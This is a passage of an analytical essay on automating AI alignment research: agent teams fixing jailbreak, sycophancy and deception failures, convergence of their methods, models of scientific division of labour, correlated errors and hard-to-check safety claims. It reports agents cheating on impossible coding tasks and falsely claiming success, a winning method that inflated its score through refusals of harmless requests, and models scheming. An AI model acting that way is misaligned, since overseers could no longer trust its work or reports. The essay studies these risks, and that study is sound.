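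Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in August and got a different result. Twenty-one teams of five agents tried to make a model resist jailbreaks. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one idea that all five agents shared, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The researchers sorted the agents' methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of each group of 11 successive methods, which would be 3 bits if all eight families were equally common.

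The teams with five ideas started out more varied, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the level when 10 of 11 methods belong to the same family. Neither kind of human guidance improved the final score.

The two studies may disagree because they gave agents different kinds of starting point. An agent with a vague direction could try many methods without leaving it, whereas the August agents received complete proposals and were allowed to drop them. Wen and colleagues also found that specific ideas Claude had generated in advance worked much worse than vague directions. The August test is stronger evidence in one respect, because it had seven teams of each type and the April comparison had only one. However, the August test covered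 only jailbreaks.

Sharing results may also make the agents' ideas more alike, because the obvious next step is to improve whichever method leads the leaderboard. When Chen and colleagues removed the leaderboard and forum in a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, sharing helps the agents make progress, even if it makes them think of similar methods.

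Convergence isn't necessarily a problem when a reliable score shows which method is best. Across the ten failures, agents that explored more widely did not do clearly better or worse. Each run achieved about 80% of its final score in its first quarter. This is weak evidence that early variety was productive, because variety declined only slightly over the average run and most searches make their easiest gains first.

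### Mostly known techniques

The agents in the August study mainly refined and combined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers in which it hadn't given in to the user. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The most common technique differed between failures, and on two of them the agents switched techniques partway through when another worked better.

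These percentages come from teams whose members read the same survey and copied each other's successes, so they don't show that 98% of independent laboratories using Claude would choose the same technique.

For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it would without it. The AI method added pairs of examples that were identical except for whether a statement in them was true. For instance, a document might say that Australia's capital is Sydney in one example and Canberra in the other. The model had to correct the first and accept the second, so it couldn't succeed just by contradicting everything.

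AI judges also found little difference in novelty. For sycophancy, the agents' winning method scored 39 out of 100 and the human idea 36. For power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. When Chen and colleagues told the system to reject any proposal that wasn't surprising enough, the winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. These methods did at least as well as the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the earlier one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse than its predecessor and barely improved on the untrained model.

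A simple filter was enough to move agents away from their usual methods, which is encouraging for anyone who wants them to explore more widely. But the result covers only two failures, and a judge may rate novelty differently than an expert would.

Wen and colleagues call most of the April methods intuitive but describe a few as "alien". One method, which reached a PGR of 0.75, keeps the training examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model already groups similar texts. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

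### What people had already decided

All of this variety was in the methods. People chose the ten failures, the benchmarks that defined them and the problem of the weak teacher, so the agents searched for fixes but did not choose research directions. The finding that human ideas didn't help therefore applies only to ideas about how to fix a given failure.

The choice of benchmarks strongly affected what the agents found. When one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Three teams that each used one jailbreak benchmark also found methods that barely worked on the others.

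People also had to anticipate bad solutions. In a week-long test on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method got 48 points, partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. The eventual winner got 22. The researchers had expected this problem and set a limit on such refusals, which ruled out 69 of the 73 methods they rejected. Without that limit, the agents' search would have favoured a less helpful model.

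If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise until someone notices it and finds a way to measure it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct AI agents in creating benchmarks, and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is consistent with the August result that agents didn't need human ideas for methods, because designing a benchmark is closer to choosing a research question than improving a score is.

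Even a carefully chosen score can fail to capture what researchers want. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often misunderstood the spirit of a task when they were given a score to raise. Each run also produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression of what had happened.

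The tests were also short. Each method in the main August experiment needed about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could try many. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and an agent would get far fewer attempts to fix it. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment research advance more slowly than research on making AI more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

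Wen and colleagues hope that giving scored problems to agents will free people for "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". If it does, agents that stay close to known methods could still widen alignment research as a whole. But cheap agents could also make scored problems more attractive to fund. A laboratory can more easily justify paying $4 an hour for a score that rises every day than paying someone for six months to ask whether the score measures the right thing. Neither experiment tracked how researchers used the time they saved.

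## When it is safe to rely on automated research

Automated research can mislead people even if every result is correct. Suppose a company runs 200 studies of a new AI model in conversations that last under an hour, and all of them correctly find that the model behaves well. The company still knows little about how the model will behave if it works by itself for a week. Five studies of week-long tasks would probably have been more useful than the last 150 studies of short conversations.

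Long before AI agents existed, philosophers of science asked how a scientific community should divide its effort if everyone can see which approach looks best.

### Why some researchers should make the worse bet

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess the structure by building toy models. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose that method. If only model-building would have worked, they never find the structure.

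Kitcher assumes that each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly, toward a limit p:

chance of success with n people = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here k measures how much difference each extra person makes. If at most one of the two methods can work, the number of people who should use the better one is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the total number of chemists, and p₁ and p₂ are the limits for the better and the worse method. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the limits are 60% for X-rays and 30% for model-building. If everyone uses X-rays, the community has a 58.9% chance of success. If 12 use X-rays and 8 build models, it has a 78.5% chance.

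With only three chemists, all three should use X-rays. Dividing workers between methods makes more sense as the workforce grows, so it is especially relevant to cheap AI agents. If 1,000 agents all used X-rays, their chance of success would be 60%. Moving 20 of them to model-building would raise it to 89%.

Human scientists compete for credit, which gives them a reason to spread out across methods. AI agents may lack that reason. If the chemists in the example are competing for a prize, one who switches to the less popular method has fewer rivals to share the credit with. Selfish chemists would settle at 15 on X-rays and 5 on model-building, for a 76% chance of success, which is much better than if they each chose the most promising method. Copies of an AI agent that are each told to pick the best method would behave like chemists who choose the most promising method without considering credit.

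Some methods need a critical mass of people before they produce anything, so nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this, because they can move a whole group at once. A person who runs hundreds of AI agents could do the same with a single instruction.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, which turned out to be right. This example favours his argument, but many other stubborn minorities have been wrong. The model also assumes that everyone knows each method's chance of success, which scientists rarely do.

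### How a field can drop the right idea

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled researchers trying to learn which of two methods is better. They use whichever looks better so far, and they learn from their own results and those of their contacts. If early results happen to make the better method look worse, everyone who sees them abandons it, and nobody then produces the data that would correct the mistake.

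In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each researcher heard from only two others found the better method more reliably, but took longer to agree, than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else. Stubborn researchers helped well-connected groups in a similar way, but groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often never agreed at all. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work like this, by keeping more solutions under consideration until the group decides.

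The effect of restricting communication between researchers depends on how hard it is to tell which method is better. In Zollman's model, the two methods succeeded 50% and 49.9% of the time, so misleading results were common. If one method were much better, almost any group would find it, and restricting communication would just waste time.

The best-known historical example is also doubtful. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, using a staining method unsuitable for detecting the bacterium that later proved to be the main cause of stomach ulcers. Many philosophers blame the study's wide influence for delaying the discovery of that cause by about 30 years. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before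 Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis.

The ulcer case still shows a field neglecting the right idea for decades, but it doesn't show that too much communication caused the neglect. Radomski and colleagues think other real examples of communication causing such neglect may be hard to find. AI agents that share every result could provide some, since they are closer to Zollman's fully connected groups than human scientists have ever been.

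### Monocultures of methods and of people

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, compare the risk to planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves a farm vulnerable to one disease. They describe a "monoculture of knowing", in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI, and a "monoculture of knowers", in which AI replaces people with different backgrounds and ways of thinking. They told *Scientific American* that a group whose members think in different ways is more likely to spot false assumptions.

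When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common relative to observations of behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to run online. AI could push psychology further in this direction, because a psychologist who can get 1,000 simulated questionnaire responses in an hour has less reason to spend a month watching how people behave.

Messeri and Crockett also warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI can help test. More capable AI wouldn't necessarily fix this, because scientists might trust it more and spend less time on hypotheses it can't help test.

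Their article is an argument about what could happen, and the evidence since then is mixed. AlphaFold, for example, drew attention to neglected proteins. But the warning about illusions is hard to dismiss, because a field that publishes more papers every year can seem to be exploring more topics even when it isn't.

### What a thousand agreeing agents prove

Agreement among many researchers is reassuring only if they could have been wrong in different ways. Suppose n AI agents estimate the same quantity. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r. Averaging all their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

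effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of estimates depends on r, the correlation between their errors. It is n when r is 0 and falls to one when r is 1. If 1,000 agents' errors correlated at 0.2 (an illustrative value, not a measured one), the effective number would be 1,000 / 200.8, or about 5. Ten such agents would already count as 3.6, so the other 990 would add only about 1.4. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 5 here, however many agents there are.

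*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found higher correlations between the errors of AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. The correlation was 0.68 between agents built on the same model, which made ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. It was 0.40 between agents built on different models, which made ten equivalent to about 2.2. A market of ten agents that shared a model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra nine agents helped.

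*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The models probably learned from much of the same text, and their developers trained them in similar ways. Some models' training data may also have included the answers to a few questions, which would distort the figures.

Forecasting errors can also correlate when nobody has made a mistake. If two people both forecast a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, their errors will be identical on every toss.

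*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that agreement is excessive only relative to some baseline. For example, if two models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 58% of them. But suppose each model is right on 95% of the easier half of the questions and 45% of the harder half. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, they will agree on 70.5% of the questions overall, because the same questions are hard for both.

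Human experts also struggle with hard questions, so errors that AI models share on those questions don't by themselves show that models are more alike than people. The cause of the errors matters less to someone deciding whether to trust 1,000 agents that agree. If nearly all of them get a question wrong, asking more agents won't help.

Correlated errors do the least harm when something other than the agents can catch them. The proof checker Lean will reject an invalid proof even if a thousand copies of a model share the blind spot that produced it. If the agents wrongly predict that a molecule will block a protein, a laboratory test will expose the mistake before any patient takes the drug. Agents' work is fairly safe to rely on once it has passed such a check, though the agents may still have overlooked better problems or molecules. Relying on it is much more dangerous when the only check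 is that the agents agree with each other.

### Why safety research is harder to check

Assessments of whether an AI model is safe often have no reliable outside check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call work without such a check a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" if human judgement about it is also systematically flawed. People can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without a precise standard, but they are probably much less reliable at judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one.

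Most sciences correct such misjudgements eventually. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. If researchers misjudge the safety of a powerful AI model, however, they may not correct the mistake until after the model is released.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, they all fail.

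The effect can be large. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers prove nothing, the chance of scheming is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

That is about 100 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

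Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI agents:

- Copies of one model share their weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and so may share its blind spots.
- If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under examination that it is being tested.
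- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These tests show that agents sometimes present bad work as good, but not that careful reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on harder tasks. Nobody has yet measured whether automated safety research contains more hidden errors than human research does.

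They also count judging whether a body of research is broad enough among the tasks that are hard to supervise. A company therefore can't fix narrow search just by asking its agents whether they have missed anything.

### Does the field already work on easy problems?

Human alignment researchers may also search too narrowly. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the field works on problems that are easy to make progress on and avoids the ones that will determine whether very capable AI is safe.

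He illustrated this with two imaginary researchers. Alice spends months on how to get an AI model to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends months on debate, in which AI models argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and stays. If this happened often, the field would gradually fill with people working on whatever gives quick results. AI agents that learned from their papers and also chased scores would probably make the imbalance worse.

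One critic replied that Alice may have given up too soon, because an argument that no perfect solution exists doesn't rule out a useful partial one. Another pointed out that many researchers once dismissed making language models larger as unoriginal, but it turned out to be extremely productive. Work that looks too easy can lead to the hard problem or to nothing, and it is difficult to tell which during the work.

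Anthropic gives good practical reasons for starting with measurable failures such as deception under pressure: benchmarks already exist, human researchers' time is the main bottleneck, and the work is comparatively safe to automate. But success on those failures should not be treated as evidence about others. Even for the ten failures in its August experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

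### Why safety researchers may need AI anyway

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Wentworth about how much of the field's work people can check. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In "conceptual research", they can rely on little except careful thought, as in philosophy.

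Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. For example, researchers can train a model to lie about a particular topic and then test whether a method detects the lies. He suggests automating such work first and using it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. This order is reasonable, but it succeeds only if checks developed on questions with known answers also work on questions without them.

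Carlsmith's main argument for automating safety research is that human researchers may otherwise have too little time. Suppose AI shortened five years of work on making models more capable to six months, while safety researchers continued at their old pace. When the more capable models arrived, the researchers would have done only a tenth of the safety work they could have done in five years. Carlsmith thinks it is extremely important for developers to slow down to leave more time, but he doubts they will slow down enough.

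A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* replied that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately measure it by something objective, such as revenue, and can recover from failures. Alignment research depends on human judgement, and a failure could be permanent. If that is right, automating both could leave safety further behind, though probably not as far as automating capabilities research alone.

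Carlsmith's argument is a strong reason to have AI agents do safety research, but it doesn't justify letting them decide whether a model is safe. He similarly distinguishes AI that can do the research as well as top human experts from a "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is good. A company could run thousands of automated experiments and still have people decide what the results mean.

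Cheap agents could also make the search wider. A junior researcher takes a career risk by spending two years on an unpopular idea, a risk that agents don't face. Agents cost $4 an hour each in the August experiment, so running ten of them on neglected ideas for 40 hours would cost $1,600. Finding someone to read the results is harder, especially if the idea is unpopular because nobody knows how to test it.

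### What each remedy would fix

Using models from different companies would reduce errors that come from one company's training. In the prediction markets, mixing models this way raised the effective number of forecasters from 1.4 to 2.2. That gain is useful, but at the same correlation even a million agents would count as only 2.5 forecasters. Mixing models would also do little about false assumptions found throughout the scientific literature, because all the models are trained on that literature.

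Assigning agents to different directions addresses the problem of Kitcher's chemists more directly. Someone running 1,000 agents could reserve 50 of them for approaches that the others have dropped, and stop them from switching for a fixed period. Agents that are free to switch may soon converge, as they did in the August experiment. But agents built on the same model could still misread their results in the same way, even if they worked in different directions.

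If people choose the questions, research is less likely to follow whatever a computer can score. But scientists in Bao and colleagues' study preferred ideas similar to their own, so a small group of like-minded experts might replace the agents' narrow search with their own. Messeri and Crockett's argument suggests that the people who choose should differ in training and background. A funder could also pick some projects by lottery from the proposals that are good enough, which would give unfashionable ideas a chance.

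Funding new data, such as the archive of protein structures behind AlphaFold, can make neglected questions answerable, which redirecting existing effort often can't do. In AI alignment, the equivalent would be measures of dangerous behaviours that no benchmark covers yet. Collecting new data is slow, and someone still has to decide what to collect. If funders pay only for data on problems that are already popular, they will strengthen the streetlight effect.

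Independent replication catches errors in individual results, as long as the second team doesn't repeat the first team's mistakes. When the Event Horizon Telescope project produced its first image of a black hole, four teams worked in isolation and used different methods before comparing their images. AI agents make computational studies easier to repeat, but running the same model on the same data again would mostly catch chance errors.

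Replication also does little to broaden a search. In the example of the ten safety papers, successfully repeating all ten would leave the chance of scheming at about 10%. One equally strong study that didn't depend on the shared theory would cut it to about 5%.
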